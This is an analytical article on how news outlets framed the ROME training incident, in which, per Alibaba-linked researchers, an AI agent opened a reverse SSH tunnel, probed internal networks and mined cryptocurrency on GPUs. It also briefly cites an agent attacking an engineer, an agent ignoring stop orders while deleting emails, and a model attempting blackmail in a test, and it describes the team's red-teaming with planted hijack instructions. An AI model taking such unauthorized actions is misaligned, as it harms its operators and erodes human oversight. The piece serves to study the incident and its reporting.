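# How the world's media reported the ROME crypto-mining agent as rogue AI

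## ROME, its makers and the terms needed to follow the story

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on an AI model called ROME, describes how an AI agent mined cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer during training. It calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools. On 7 March 2026 the American news site Axios reported the same event under the headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

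The report had been public since 31 December 2025 and was revised on 4 January 2026. It is mostly an engineering document. The team had built a set of software for training AI agents, and they used it to train a model, ROME, to show that the software works.

### The team and the model

The report has 90 authors and a collective byline, "ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team". The first three names are software the team built; Wang and colleagues do not spell out "DT". At least part of the team belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, though Axios described the team only as "Alibaba-affiliated". Alibaba's *ROLL*, the public page for the training software, credits the Taotian Future Living Lab and the Alibaba AI Engine Team, and lists the developer as Alibaba's shopping division, Taobao and Tmall, and the parent group. Alibaba's *Join ROCK and the Intelligent Engine AI Infra Team*,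 a recruitment page, lists ROCK and ROLL among the projects of a department that also builds the company's search, recommendation and advertising systems.

ROME stands for "ROME is Obviously an Agentic ModEl", a programmers' joke in which the acronym contains itself. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce more text. A chatbot uses such a model to give one answer to one question, while an agent uses it over many steps. The model produces a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and uses it to produce the next request. Programmers call the things an agent can use in this way its tools. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that could take a programming job from the first request to working code, correcting itself along the way. They also had in mind other multi-step tasks, such as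 planning a trip.

ROME has about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. It uses only about 3 billion of them at a time because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides many of the parameters into groups and uses a few groups for each piece of text. The team started from Qwen3-MoE, an existing Alibaba model of this type.

ROME was a middling model for its time, so whatever happened during training did not require an exceptionally capable system. Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 57.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs real faults in published software. A Qwen coding model of the same size reached 46.3 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the American company Anthropic, reached 69.6 percent. ROME failed about three in four tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's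 command line.

Anyone can download ROME. The download page, FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B*, advertises "Production-Grade Safety" and says the makers tested the model against risks such as unauthorized access, but it does not mention mining or tunnels.

### How the team trained it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the training stage that matters here. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. ROME went through RL last, after learning to imitate text and recorded examples of other models at work. Unlike those earlier stages, RL does not show the model which steps to take.

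Three pieces of software shared the work. ROLL handled the training itself, starting the attempts, collecting the scores and updating the model's parameters.

ROCK ran the sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment in which a program can crash or delete files without harming anything outside it. ROCK gives every task its own sandbox, and Wang and colleagues write that it can run tens of thousands at once. It also limits what each sandbox can reach over the network, and one of its components controls outgoing connections, the kind that later caused the trouble.

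The third piece, iFlow CLI, managed the model's context. A language model works only from the text it is given at each step, and for an agent that text has to include the task, the steps so far and their results. iFlow CLI assembled this text and shortened it when it grew too long. iFlow also offered the tool as a free coding assistant, but announced that it would shut down on 17 April 2026.

The model ran on separate machines outside the sandbox. Each time the agent needed its next step, the sandbox sent a request to those machines and received the text the model produced. The agent's supporting software and the code the model had asked for ran inside the sandbox.

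In one round of training, the task might be to repair a program that sorts dates in the wrong order. ROCK starts a sandbox containing the program's files. iFlow CLI assembles the context and sends it to the model, which produces reasoning and then a request, perhaps to list the files. The sandbox returns the list, iFlow CLI adds it to the context, and the model produces its next request. This repeats, sometimes for several minutes, until the agent finishes or runs out of room in the context. The complete record of actions and results is called a trajectory.

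To score the attempt, the system then copies in a set of tests, small programs that check whether the dates come out in order. The team held these back during the attempt so that the agent could not write code to fit them. The attempt earns a reward only if every test passes. ROLL then uses the results of many such attempts to adjust the model's parameters, and the updated model makes the next batch of attempts.

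The ROLL Team's *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), an earlier paper on the training software, gives the usual reason for scoring only the end result: the steps in between are hard to judge reliably, especially when nobody has recorded what the correct steps would be. By contrast, a test suite clearly shows whether the program works.

That leaves the problem of sharing out the credit among the steps. Wang and colleagues cut each trajectory into chunks, where a chunk is everything the model produces between one exchange with the environment and the next, usually ending in a request to use a tool. Chunk number *k* receives the credit

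*G*ₖ = *γ*^Δ × *R*,

where *R* is the final reward, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end of the attempt, and *γ* is a number no greater than one. If *γ* were 0.95 (a value chosen here only for illustration), a step ten chunks before the end would receive about 60 percent of the credit that the last step receives.

Under the formula, every chunk of a successful attempt can earn some credit, including one that did nothing for the repair. The reward also contains no deduction for anything else the agent did along the way, so if a repair passed the tests, the score does not show whether the agent also did something unrelated. This does not explain why an agent would start to mine cryptocurrency.

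### Firewalls, mining and tunnels

A firewall filters traffic between a computer network and the outside world. It checks each connection against a list of rules, then lets it through, blocks it or raises an alert. Most organizations restrict incoming connections much more than outgoing ones, because their own machines need to fetch web pages and software all day. A firewall belonging to Alibaba's cloud computing business first alerted the team.

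Cryptomining is a way of earning digital money with computing power. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records its transactions in a ledger shared by many computers instead of at a bank. The computers compete to add the next batch of entries by trying enormous quantities of numbers until one satisfies a mathematical condition, and the winner receives new coins. Mining uses a great deal of electricity, so it is most profitable when someone else pays for it. Intruders who break into company servers often install mining software for that reason, and security staff know to watch for the network traffic it produces. Some cryptocurrencies are well suited to mining on graphics processors (GPUs), the same chips that AI companies use for training, and mining on a GPU leaves less capacity for its intended work.

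SSH, short for "secure shell", is a standard method for controlling one computer from another over an encrypted connection. Normally, someone outside a network connects to a machine inside it, and a firewall can block the connection. In a reverse SSH tunnel, the machine inside starts the connection. Firewall rules may well allow this because the connection is outgoing, but once it is open, the computer at the other end can send its own traffic back through it.

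Engineers set up such tunnels for legitimate reasons, such as repairing a machine they cannot reach directly. Axios explained the term as "opening a hidden backdoor". A tunnel can serve as a backdoor, but it does not have to be hidden. Wang and colleagues call it a remote access channel that starts from the inside and can cancel out the filtering of incoming traffic. Security teams have reason to take this seriously, because a tunnel gives whoever controls the outside computer a way in.

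Instrumental convergence, a term from the theory of AI risk, is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. Money and computing power would help both an agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to sell as many shoes as possible, and neither could reach its goal if someone switched it off. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), a short news item about ROME, introduced the idea in one sentence, giving staying alive and gaining power in the world as examples.

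The thesis is a prediction about what capable agents would tend to do. Evidence that a particular agent confirms it would need to show that the agent sought the money or the computing power in order to do better at its task. Wang and colleagues also use the word "instrumental", in the phrase "instrumental side effects", but a side effect is something that happens without being the aim. Readers who know the theory may focus on "instrumental", while those who don't will probably focus on "side effects".

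### What a frame is

Two accounts can agree on nearly every fact and still leave readers with different ideas of what happened. Media scholars call this framing. In the article *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) described it as selecting parts of a perceived reality and making them "more salient" in a text, which means making them easier to notice, find meaning in and remember.

Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent took the certain option. Other people were told that 400 would die for certain under one program, while the other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent of them took the certain option,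 although the outcomes were the same in both versions.

According to Entman, a frame can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the rebels' opponents. A text need not do all four, and a single sentence can do several at once. What a text omits may matter as much as what it includes, because readers seldom supply a missing explanation themselves.

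Entman also observes that even one mention in an obscure part of a text can be salient if it fits ideas the reader already holds. He adds that a frame in a text does not prove an effect on the audience. Comparing headlines about ROME therefore shows what newspapers told their readers, but not necessarily what those readers came to believe.

The four functions are easiest to see in a fault that nobody finds mysterious. One night a hospital's backup program copies the same files again and again until the shared disk is full, and in the morning the doctors cannot open their patients' records. The hospital's own account might run like this:

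- Problem: doctors had no access to records for three hours.
- Cause: a technician had entered the wrong setting the day before.
- Judgment: the department was careless, since nobody checked the change.
- Remedy: a second person must approve new settings.

A local newspaper could report the same night under the headline "Backup program runs wild and locks doctors out". The problem is still the missing records, but the cause is now the program. The story leaves out the technician and the carelessness, and the natural remedy is to get rid of the software.

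## What the technical report says happened

The only first-hand account of the incident fills two paragraphs on page 15 of the report. They open a section titled "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", in the part on training data, and explain why the team then built a collection of safety examples. The abstract, introduction and conclusion do not mention the incident. Wang and colleagues describe the events roughly in the order they experienced them, starting with the alarm.

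### From the alarm to the agent

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security rule violations from the ROME team's training servers, and the team met urgently to deal with them. According to the report, the first sign of trouble came from security monitoring rather than from "training curves", the graphs engineers use to follow a model's progress.

The alerts were severe and varied. Some concerned traffic that looked like cryptomining. Others concerned attempts to "probe or access" resources on the internal network, which means that something on the training servers was trying to find or reach other machines. Wang and colleagues mention the probing only once and do not say whether any of the attempts succeeded. A security team would normally take probing at least as seriously as mining, because intruders also probe networks to find their next target.

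At first the team treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

The violations then recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. This made a one-time accident less likely but did not rule out an intruder. The team therefore compared the firewall's timestamps for the suspicious connections with the training system's records of what the agent was doing and when. The outgoing traffic "consistently coincided" with specific episodes (attempts at a task) in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

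Timing alone would be weak evidence. ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so almost any alert would coincide with some agent's tool call by chance. A match is meaningful only if the traffic came from the machine that hosted a particular episode, within seconds of a particular command. The phrase "specific episodes" suggests that the team checked this, but the report gives no example.

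The researchers' better evidence comes from the model's logs for those episodes, where they found the agent "proactively initiating" the tool calls and code that led to the network traffic. If they read the logs correctly, the model's output started the chain of events.

This finding does not rule out the team's first guess, that the rules for outgoing traffic were faulty. An agent can open a forbidden connection only if the network allows it, so the agent may have made the connections and the rules may also have been wrong. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that ROCK has "strong sandbox isolation". They also describe a feature of iFlow CLI that can intercept destructive commands before they run. They do not say whether either safeguard was active during the incident or, if so, why it failed.

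### The tunnel and the graphics processors

The second paragraph describes two acts. In the one that the authors found most striking, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel and "used" it. The tunnel linked a cloud instance (a virtual machine in Alibaba's data centers) with an outside IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet). The report warns that such a channel can "erode supervisory control" as well as endanger the firewall's filtering.

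The report describes the tunnel as "used", which means it carried traffic and was more than an unused weakness in the defenses. The authors do not say what it carried or in which direction.

The report's wording also leaves unclear whether the agent's code was running inside or outside the sandbox. A sandbox is a program on a host machine, and a connection from inside it normally leaves through that host. The firewall could therefore have detected a connection from the cloud instance whether the code had left the sandbox or had connected from inside it.

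The team describes the mining in a single sentence, writing that they "also observed the unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity for cryptocurrency mining". The sentence does not name who did it, although the surrounding text leaves little doubt that they mean the agent. They list the harm as less computing power for training, higher costs, and "legal and reputational exposure", but give no figures for any of these.

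It is also unclear how code from a sandbox reached the GPUs, since the model ran on other machines. Some sandboxes may have had their own GPUs, since ROCK lets users choose each sandbox's resources. In that case the agent misused equipment the team had given it. If the code instead reached GPUs outside the sandbox, it got through a barrier, which would be a much more serious failure. The phrase "diverting compute away from training" fits the second reading slightly better, but an engineer could easily use it for the first.

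### The cause the authors offer

Wang and colleagues report that the task prompts did not ask for tunneling or mining, and that the tasks did not require either. They conclude that the acts "emerged as *instrumental side effects* of autonomous tool use under RL optimization".

The phrase describes the circumstances in which the acts occurred, but the report does not explain how those circumstances led to a mining program. "Autonomous tool use" means that the agent chose its own commands, with nobody approving each one. "Under RL optimization" means that it did so during the reinforcement learning stage of training. "Side effects" means that the acts were by-products of that process.

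Wang and colleagues do not publish either of two comparisons that could test whether RL was responsible. The first is between the number of violations per thousand episodes before RL began and the number after several rounds of it. A rising rate would point to RL, while a steady one would suggest that the behavior came from an earlier stage. The second is between the scores of episodes that involved mining and the scores of similar episodes that did not. If the mining episodes passed their tests more often, RL would have strengthened whatever the agent did in them, including the mining.

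The report's wording also becomes more confident within the paragraph. Early on, the observations "suggest" that an agent "can spontaneously produce" hazardous behavior during RL. A few sentences later, the events "emerged as" side effects of RL. The first claim is about as strong as the evidence allows, so quoting only the second presents a hypothesis as a finding.

"Instrumental" is an odd word here, because the report has just said that the task did not require these acts. An act can help without being required, but the report never explains how a tunnel or cryptocurrency would have helped a programming agent pass its tests.

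### The tone of the passage

The text is partly an incident report and partly a story. The authors call the behavior "unanticipated", "unauthorized" and "hazardous", and say it arose "without any explicit instruction". They find it more troubling that it arose "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox". They then say they are "impressed by the capabilities of agentic LLMs" but conclude that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

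The words "rogue" and "escape" do not appear in the report. The nearest equivalents are the phrase about the sandbox and a remark that the agent's behavior violated "the assumed execution boundary". The adjectives "intended" and "assumed" are cautious, since they describe a boundary that the engineers believed was in place, whether or not anything enforced it.

The report's wording is not neutral, however. It says the agent acted "proactively" and "spontaneously", and that the mining was "quietly" drawing power away from training. These words suggest initiative and perhaps stealth, though "quietly" may mean only that nobody noticed at first. The passage does not attribute a wish, a plan or a decision to the agent, which it calls "the agent" rather than ROME. The report uses such language more freely elsewhere. It says one of the earlier training stages is meant to foster "the ability to form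 intentions, maintain goals over time", which a journalist could cite to justify writing about what the agent wanted.

Entman's four functions of a frame are all present:

- Problem: an agent did dangerous things that nobody had asked for.
- Cause: tool use under RL.
- Judgment: current models are not safe or controllable enough.
- Remedy: better training data.

The report faults models in general. It does not blame the sandbox or whoever set the rules for outgoing traffic, even though the team's first suspicions included those rules. This is convenient for a team whose report promotes its software as "secure". The diagnosis may still be right, but the two paragraphs do not contain enough information for an outsider to tell.

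### What the team did about it

After the incident, the team gathered the logs "across the entire dataset" and ran a statistical analysis of the unsafe behavior. The report gives three categories but none of the statistics.

Safety and security requires that an agent not take harmful actions on its own or follow malicious instructions. Controllability requires it to stay within the limits people have set, even over a long task, and to take no irreversible step without explicit permission. Trustworthiness requires that people can follow and check what the agent did. It also rules out inventing facts, tampering with logs and "concealing side objectives".

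These categories are standards for agents in general, not a list of what this agent did. The technical report describes no instance of the agent hiding a goal or altering a log.

The team next assembled a stock of risky scenarios. It collected some, bought others and generated the rest. It also built a red-teaming system. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system in order to find its weak points, and this system did so by planting hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks. It had three ways of planting them:

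- in the prompt, for example as an instruction that tries to hijack the agent
- in the project's files, as a malicious file or a software component with a known weakness
- in the tools, through a misleading description or a tool that does more than it should

In the report's example, an agent editing code comes under subtle pressure to change protected system files because this looks like a quick way to finish. The same could happen to an agent asked to fix a program that sorts dates in the wrong order. The system might place a note in the project's files advising programmers to switch off a security check before running the tests. A careless agent would follow the advice, fix the sorting and pass.

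For these tasks, Wang and colleagues then produced "golden" trajectories, in which an agent does the work without the unsafe step. In the example, the golden trajectory would repair the sorting and leave the security check alone. They intended these trajectories for later training, both by imitation and by RL. They do not explain how the trajectories were used in RL, where the reward depends only on the tests. The trajectories could have served as expert solutions, because the training method starts some attempts partway through an expert's solution and trains the model to imitate the part already done.

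The remedy only partly fits the incident. The red-team tasks train the model to resist temptations that someone has planted, but in the incident the report describes, nobody had planted a temptation or asked for the behavior. A model that has learned to ignore bad advice in a project's files might still start mining in a project that contains no such advice. Training on many examples of respecting limits could lead a model to respect them more generally, but that would need testing.

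The researchers tested ROME on command-line work, tool use and general agent tasks such as web research and shopping. They did not report how often the model does something unsafe, either before or after the new training. They describe the work as unfinished, promise a more systematic study and call for "sustained community attention".

All of these measures concern data and training. The passage does not mention any change to the firewall, sandboxes or network rules, so Axios went beyond it in reporting "tighter restrictions". The team probably made some changes there after the incident, but they do not report any.

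### What the passage leaves out

The two paragraphs give a reporter few facts for a news story. The missing details are ordinary, and most would have fit in a short table.

The passage gives the time only as "early one morning", which could be any morning before the report appeared on 31 December 2025. When the story reached the press in March, the event was at least two months old and possibly much older. A reporter needs the date to avoid presenting the event as fresh news and to work out which version of the model and the software was running.

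The report doesn't include a count of episodes either. Wang and colleagues trained ROME on more than a million trajectories. "Recurred intermittently" could describe ten bad episodes in a million, a rate of one in 100,000 that a team might never see again, or ten thousand, a rate of one in a hundred that would make the agent unusable in most companies. Wang and colleagues presumably have a number, since they write that they analyzed the logs statistically.

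The report also omits the task the agent was working on. The training material covered many kinds of work, including system administration, where opening an SSH connection can be normal. Opening the tunnel would look like clumsy overreach if the agent had been configuring a server, but much stranger if it had been sorting dates. Without knowing the task, nobody can judge whether the money or computing power would have been of any use to the agent.

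The logs would help even more, since the technical report includes none of the model's commands, code or reasoning. A single command might show whether the model wrote an instruction to mine or ran an innocent-looking program that did the mining by itself. The reasoning, if the team kept it, might include a stated purpose. Such text doesn't reliably show why a model acts, but it is the only evidence a reporter could have for writing that the agent "wanted" or "decided" something.

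The technical report does not name the cryptocurrency or give the amount mined. Many cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger, so a reporter who knew the coin and the receiving address could look up what arrived and perhaps who controls the account. The amount would distinguish a real theft of computing power from a failed attempt. The firewall detected traffic "consistent with" mining and the team observed GPUs at work on it, but neither fact shows that the mining earned anything.

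The most important omission may be the address of the outside computer at the far end of the tunnel. If that computer belonged to a researcher on the team, the episode would be embarrassing but harmless. If it belonged to a criminal group, this would be a very different security incident, and the agent might not be the main actor. A comment in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that such a tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an outside attacker who wanted to look around. The technical report does not give the address or identify its owner, and it does not mention any attempt to find out.

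It is also unclear whether the tunnel and the mining were connected. Wang and colleagues describe the tunnel and then, in the same paragraph, write that they "also" observed mining, which reads more like two separate findings than two steps of one plan. They do not say whether the two happened in the same episode, or even in the same run. A story in which the agent breaks out to make money depends on a connection between them.

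The passage does not say whether anyone halted a run, although Semafor told its readers that ROME "was stopped". The violations recurred across several runs, so training evidently continued, or restarted, after the first alarm. The team may have judged the danger to be small, or may not yet have connected the alerts with the agent.

### Versions and replies

The authors revised the report on 4 January 2026, four days after the first version and two months before the press coverage. The revision was therefore not a response to journalists, and anyone who wanted the missing details had to ask for them.

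At least two outlets asked for comment. Axios contacted the research team and Alibaba for its story of 7 March, and neither responded immediately. The Block, a news site that covers cryptocurrency, also received no immediate response for its article the next day, *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). It had also tried the lead author, Weixun Wang. The lack of response covers only the time before publication, which may have been a few hours, and both stories appeared on a weekend.

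On 9 March, Oramas (2026) wrote on an Australian cryptocurrency site, in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, that Alibaba "said it responded" by tightening the sandbox and filtering the training data. This reads like a company statement, but Oramas cites none, and the part about training data resembles what was already in the report. No later reply from Alibaba or the authors has turned up, though one in Chinese or to a single outlet could easily have been missed.

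## How the story spread, from an unnoticed paper to worldwide news

### Nine quiet weeks

*Let It Flow* went online on New Year's Eve 2025, and for the next nine weeks hardly anyone seems to have mentioned the two paragraphs on page 15. In the LessWrong thread *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, which reprints the passage in full, one participant asks why the story took so long to reach the mainstream. Another replies that the incident is an anecdote in the safety section of a paper about something else, from one of the less famous AI companies. Most such sections are boilerplate, so most readers skim them.

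That is probably most of the explanation, since neither the title nor the abstract hints at the incident. As another participant pointed out, it is harder to explain why the authors did not draw attention to it themselves. They would presumably have announced it if they had believed it was a milestone in the history of AI. They mentioned it once, as the reason for collecting safety data, which is what a team might well do after an awkward security problem.

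### Long's post

The paper went unnoticed until Alexander Long posted about it on X, formerly Twitter. Long is the founder and chief executive of Pluralis, a company that researches "decentralized" AI, which means training one model across computers belonging to many different people. He singled out the safety passage, calling it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report," according to The Block.

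Accounts date Long's post to 6 or 7 March 2026. *Alibaba's AI Agent Mined Crypto Without Permission* (2026), an article that a blog reposted on 5 April, gives the earlier date. Post numbers on X encode the time of posting, which provides some independent evidence. The LessWrong thread links to an X post by Max Spero of Pangram Labs about running the paper through the company's software for detecting AI-written text. Its number corresponds to 06:34 UTC on 7 March, when it was still the evening of 6 March in California. Spero was probably reacting to the sudden interest in the paper, so Long had probably posted by then. If so, Long posted when it was still 6 March in at least part of the United States and may already have been 7 March in Asia or Australia, so both dates can be right.

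The reposted article is also the only source for the post's reported 1.7 million views, and it gives the number without its origin. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so even an accurate count would not show how many people read the screenshot of dense technical prose.

### The first weekend

Axios published its story on Saturday, 7 March. It quoted the technical report but did not mention Long or say how it had found a passage that nearly everyone had overlooked since December. Given the timing, Long's post is the most likely source.

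All of the Axios story's quotations from the report come from the two paragraphs about the incident. Axios quoted the statement that no prompt had requested tunneling or mining, but stopped at a semicolon before the authors' phrase about "instrumental side effects". An outlet that relied on Axios alone would not have seen the authors' own explanation.

Some outlets did rely on Axios. *Chinese AI agent decided to start mining cryptocurrency against instructions*, from the Ukrainian technology site hi-tech.ua, cites Axios as its source. *The AI agent autonomously initiated cryptocurrency mining during training* (2026), a newsflash from the crypto news service ChainCatcher, probably paraphrases Axios. Its opening follows the Axios report almost phrase by phrase, including the detail that the mining triggered "internal security alarms". The newsflash is time-stamped 21:50 on 7 March, which was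 still Saturday morning in New York if the stamp is in Beijing time.

Neither Alibaba nor the authors seem to have replied to any newspaper, but someone on the team appears to have replied on X. An account called FutureLab2025, whose name resembles that of the Alibaba lab behind the training software, posted an explanation at 03:50 UTC on Sunday, 8 March, judging by the post's ID number. According to the post, which a participant in the LessWrong thread quotes, the team had given a model a security audit that involved investigating abnormal processor use on a server, and the model "went off-script" and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner. Whether or not this explanation is accurate, it includes the model's task, one of the details missing from the technical report.

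The Block published about 17 hours later, on Sunday afternoon in New York. Its statement that nobody had immediately responded may be accurate, since a post on X is not a reply to a reporter. But the article didn't tell readers that an explanation was already public.

Reports over the following days also missed the post. On 9 March the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried an item saying there had been no formal public response, citing the Chinese crypto news site Odaily. QOSHE's *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a copy of a column from the Melbourne newspaper The Age, reported on 10 March that the researchers and their employer had not responded. None of the other March news stories discussed here mentions the post either. It appeared on the same network where the story had taken off, but the account name contains neither "Alibaba" nor "ROME", and by then reporters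 were working from the paper and from one another.

### Why crypto sites moved early

In the first few days, most versions of the story came from sites that cover cryptocurrency. Long's position helps explain this. Decentralized AI has close ties to the crypto business, and the exchange OKX had carried Long's posts in a feed for its users. According to *Alibaba's AI Agent Mined Crypto Without Permission*, Ryan Adams, a co-founder of the crypto media company Bankless, picked up the post within hours. People in the industry were therefore likely to see the passage before most general reporters did.

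The subject also suited a theme these sites were already covering. Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say* presents ROME as part of a boom in agents that handle money. It reports that a company called Alchemy had launched a system the month before that lets agents buy computing credits with a digital currency pegged to the dollar. For readers who followed such products, an agent that mined coins unasked was news about their own market, while for a general newspaper the mining was mostly a colorful detail in a story about AI safety.

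The Block similarly linked the ROME story to Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading bot that had accidentally sent a stranger about $250,000 worth of its own tokens the month before. The two incidents have little in common, since The Block attributed the bot's transfer to an apparent software error.

Speed probably mattered too, because the story broke on a weekend, when crypto markets were still trading. ChainCatcher's newsflash sits on a page that also lists the current prices of more than a dozen coins. A newsflash needs only a few sentences, which someone can write without reading a technical report.

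### What each newsroom worked from

Long's post included a screenshot of the passage, so reporters could quote it without reading the report. Details from elsewhere in the report are better evidence that they read it. The Block gives ROME's size, the number of parameters active at a time and the January revision, so its reporter had at least looked well beyond the screenshot. *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, in Tom's Hardware, cites the section by number and quotes the authors on their test results. *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, the English version of a German article from heise online, mentions travel planning, which is unrelated to the incident.

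Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* appeared some weeks after the Axios story. Its writer clearly knew the report, because the article gives the date of the first version and explains what ROCK, ROLL and iFlow CLI do. But it also says that the researchers "tightened the restrictions for ROME and bolstered its training processes". The claim about restrictions cannot have come from the report. It probably came from Axios, which had written that the team "added tighter restrictions for the model and improved its training process". Live Science could have made the same mistake independently, but it makes the same two claims in the same order.

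The table sets out what eight stories show of their sources. "No sign" means that the story does not mention a request for comment.

| Outlet | Published in 2026 | Apparent sources | Request for comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 7 March | the report | team and Alibaba; no immediate reply |
| The Block | 8 March | the report and Long's post | Alibaba, the teams and the lead author; no immediate reply |
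| Semafor | 9 March | the report and Axios | no sign |
| Cointelegraph | about 9 March | the report | no sign |
| The Age, as copied by QOSHE | 10 March | the report | researchers and employer; no reply |
| Tom's Hardware | March | the report | no sign |
| heise online | March | the report | no sign |
| Live Science | some weeks later | the report, probably also Axios | no sign |

None of the eight stories quotes an independent expert, so nearly everything they say about the event relies on the account of the people whose servers were involved. The lack of an expert is a bigger weakness than the unanswered emails, because a company may refuse to talk, but thousands of people investigate break-ins for a living. One of them could have explained what mining traffic and an outgoing tunnel usually mean on a company's servers, and which questions to put to Alibaba.

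The columnist in The Age came closest to doing this work. The columnist treats the event as uncertain ("If the incident is real"), notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed and complains that it gives "scant details" of the mining, but then argues that the specifics matter less than the team's decision to carry on with the model.

Commenters on LessWrong examined the story more closely than any of these newsrooms, and anyone who read the whole thread was better informed than a reader of Axios or The Block. The opening post was no more careful than the press coverage. It said the model "simply concluded" that money would help with its task, a motive that appears nowhere in the technical report. But another participant challenged this claim in the comments, others argued over what "instrumental" meant, and one found the team's explanation on X.

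### Copies of copies

A web search for ROME in mid-March would have turned up dozens of stories, but many were the same few texts on different sites. MEXC, which runs a news page for its traders, carried at least six items about the incident within a few days, most of them reposts.

One of these is MEXC's *The AI That Went Rogue*, a repost from the site CoinCentral, which seems to have combined articles from The Block and Cointelegraph. It closely follows The Block's article. Both describe ROME as "a 30-billion-parameter open-source model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-MoE architecture", credit Long, and compare ROME with Lobstar Wilde and with an Anthropic model that attempted blackmail in a safety test. A sentence about ROME's developers looks more like Cointelegraph's.

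The Cryptonomist (2026) published a fourth version on 9 March, with much of the same wording lightly changed. For example, The Block and CoinCentral wrote "designed to plan and execute", while The Cryptonomist wrote "built to plan and execute". MEXC reposted that version as well.

The line about requests for comment changed from one outlet to another. The Block had reported that nobody "immediately" responded. CoinCentral dropped the word "immediately", which made a few hours without an answer sound like a refusal, or close to one. The Cryptonomist wrote that Alibaba and the lead researchers did not respond "according to the report". A reader could easily take this to mean the technical report, as if its authors had written that they did not answer questions about it. The writer more likely meant a news story. Nothing indicates that The Cryptonomist contacted anyone itself.

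Interpretations spread in the same way. The Block explained the paper's phrase about side effects by writing that the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. "Apparently" shows that this was The Block's interpretation. The next day Oramas wrote that researchers "confirmed" the behavior was not programmed, "with ROME apparently determining" that extra computing power and "financial capacity" would help. That idea is not in the paper, and the unusual phrase "financial capacity", which The Block had used, suggests that Oramas took it from there. Oramas's wording also makes the researchers seem to have confirmed the idea. MEXC published Oramas's article on its own site the same day.

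Another article, Coin Edition's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Runs Unauthorized Crypto Mining During Training*, spread to even more sites. BitcoinEthereumNews published a copy, MEXC copied that version on 11 March as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Runs Unauthorized Crypto Mining* (2026), and the data site CryptoRank posted an excerpt with a link to Coin Edition. One of the article's summary points attributes the mining to instrumental convergence, as though this were an established finding. A reader who saw that claim on three or four sites might reasonably think that several reporters had checked it.

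MEXC also reposted Coinfomania's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent Attempts Unauthorized Crypto Mining*, which assured its readers that the researchers had stopped the agent "swiftly".

General newspapers syndicate too. The news aggregator Newswav carried a story from the British newspaper The Independent as *Rogue AI secretly hijacked computers to mine crypto, researchers reveal*. This practice is ordinary and usually harmless, since the copy is faithful and the original had an editor, but it means that anyone judging the evidence can't infer the number of sources from the number of stories. In this case there were perhaps ten original stories, all based on the same two paragraphs.

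### An argument and a database entry

By late March, people were using the incident as an example in broader arguments. On 27 March, Fortune published *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a commentary by David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI. The commentary lists ROME as the last of three incidents in three weeks. In the other two, an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and an agent belonging to a safety director at Meta deleted emails in bulk while ignoring orders to stop.

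The argument treats the three incidents as a pattern because they happened so close together, so the dates matter. Krueger says ROME's mining happened "last week". By then the technical report had been public for twelve weeks, the mining itself was older still, and even the Axios story was almost three weeks old. Krueger may have written the text in mid-March and published it later, in which case "last week" is when Krueger heard the news.

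Krueger is also the only writer in the mainstream press discussed here to mention the team's explanation. In the opening paragraph, Krueger writes that the incident came "with no explanation offered". Krueger later writes that nobody knows why it happened "despite a confusing tweet from the researchers responsible", but doesn't say what the researchers tweeted.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of harm and near-harm from AI. An AI system used news coverage to write the summary in the monitor's entry on ROME, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*. The summary describes the tunnels as "covert", a word that The Block used but Wang and colleagues did not. The entry is not official confirmation, though it can look like it, and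 the page carries a warning that its contents do not represent the OECD's views.

The entry also explains why the event counts as an incident, a label for events that caused actual harm. It cites a lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot, agents that deleted emails, outages at Amazon's cloud business and AI toys that shared explicit material with children. None of these concerns ROME. The software evidently drew on a roundup of AI news and used the other items in it to justify the label. The label may still be defensible, since the authors say the mining used up their computing power and cost them money. But a researcher who counts entries in the monitor would be counting ROME as a confirmed harm on the basis of unrelated events.

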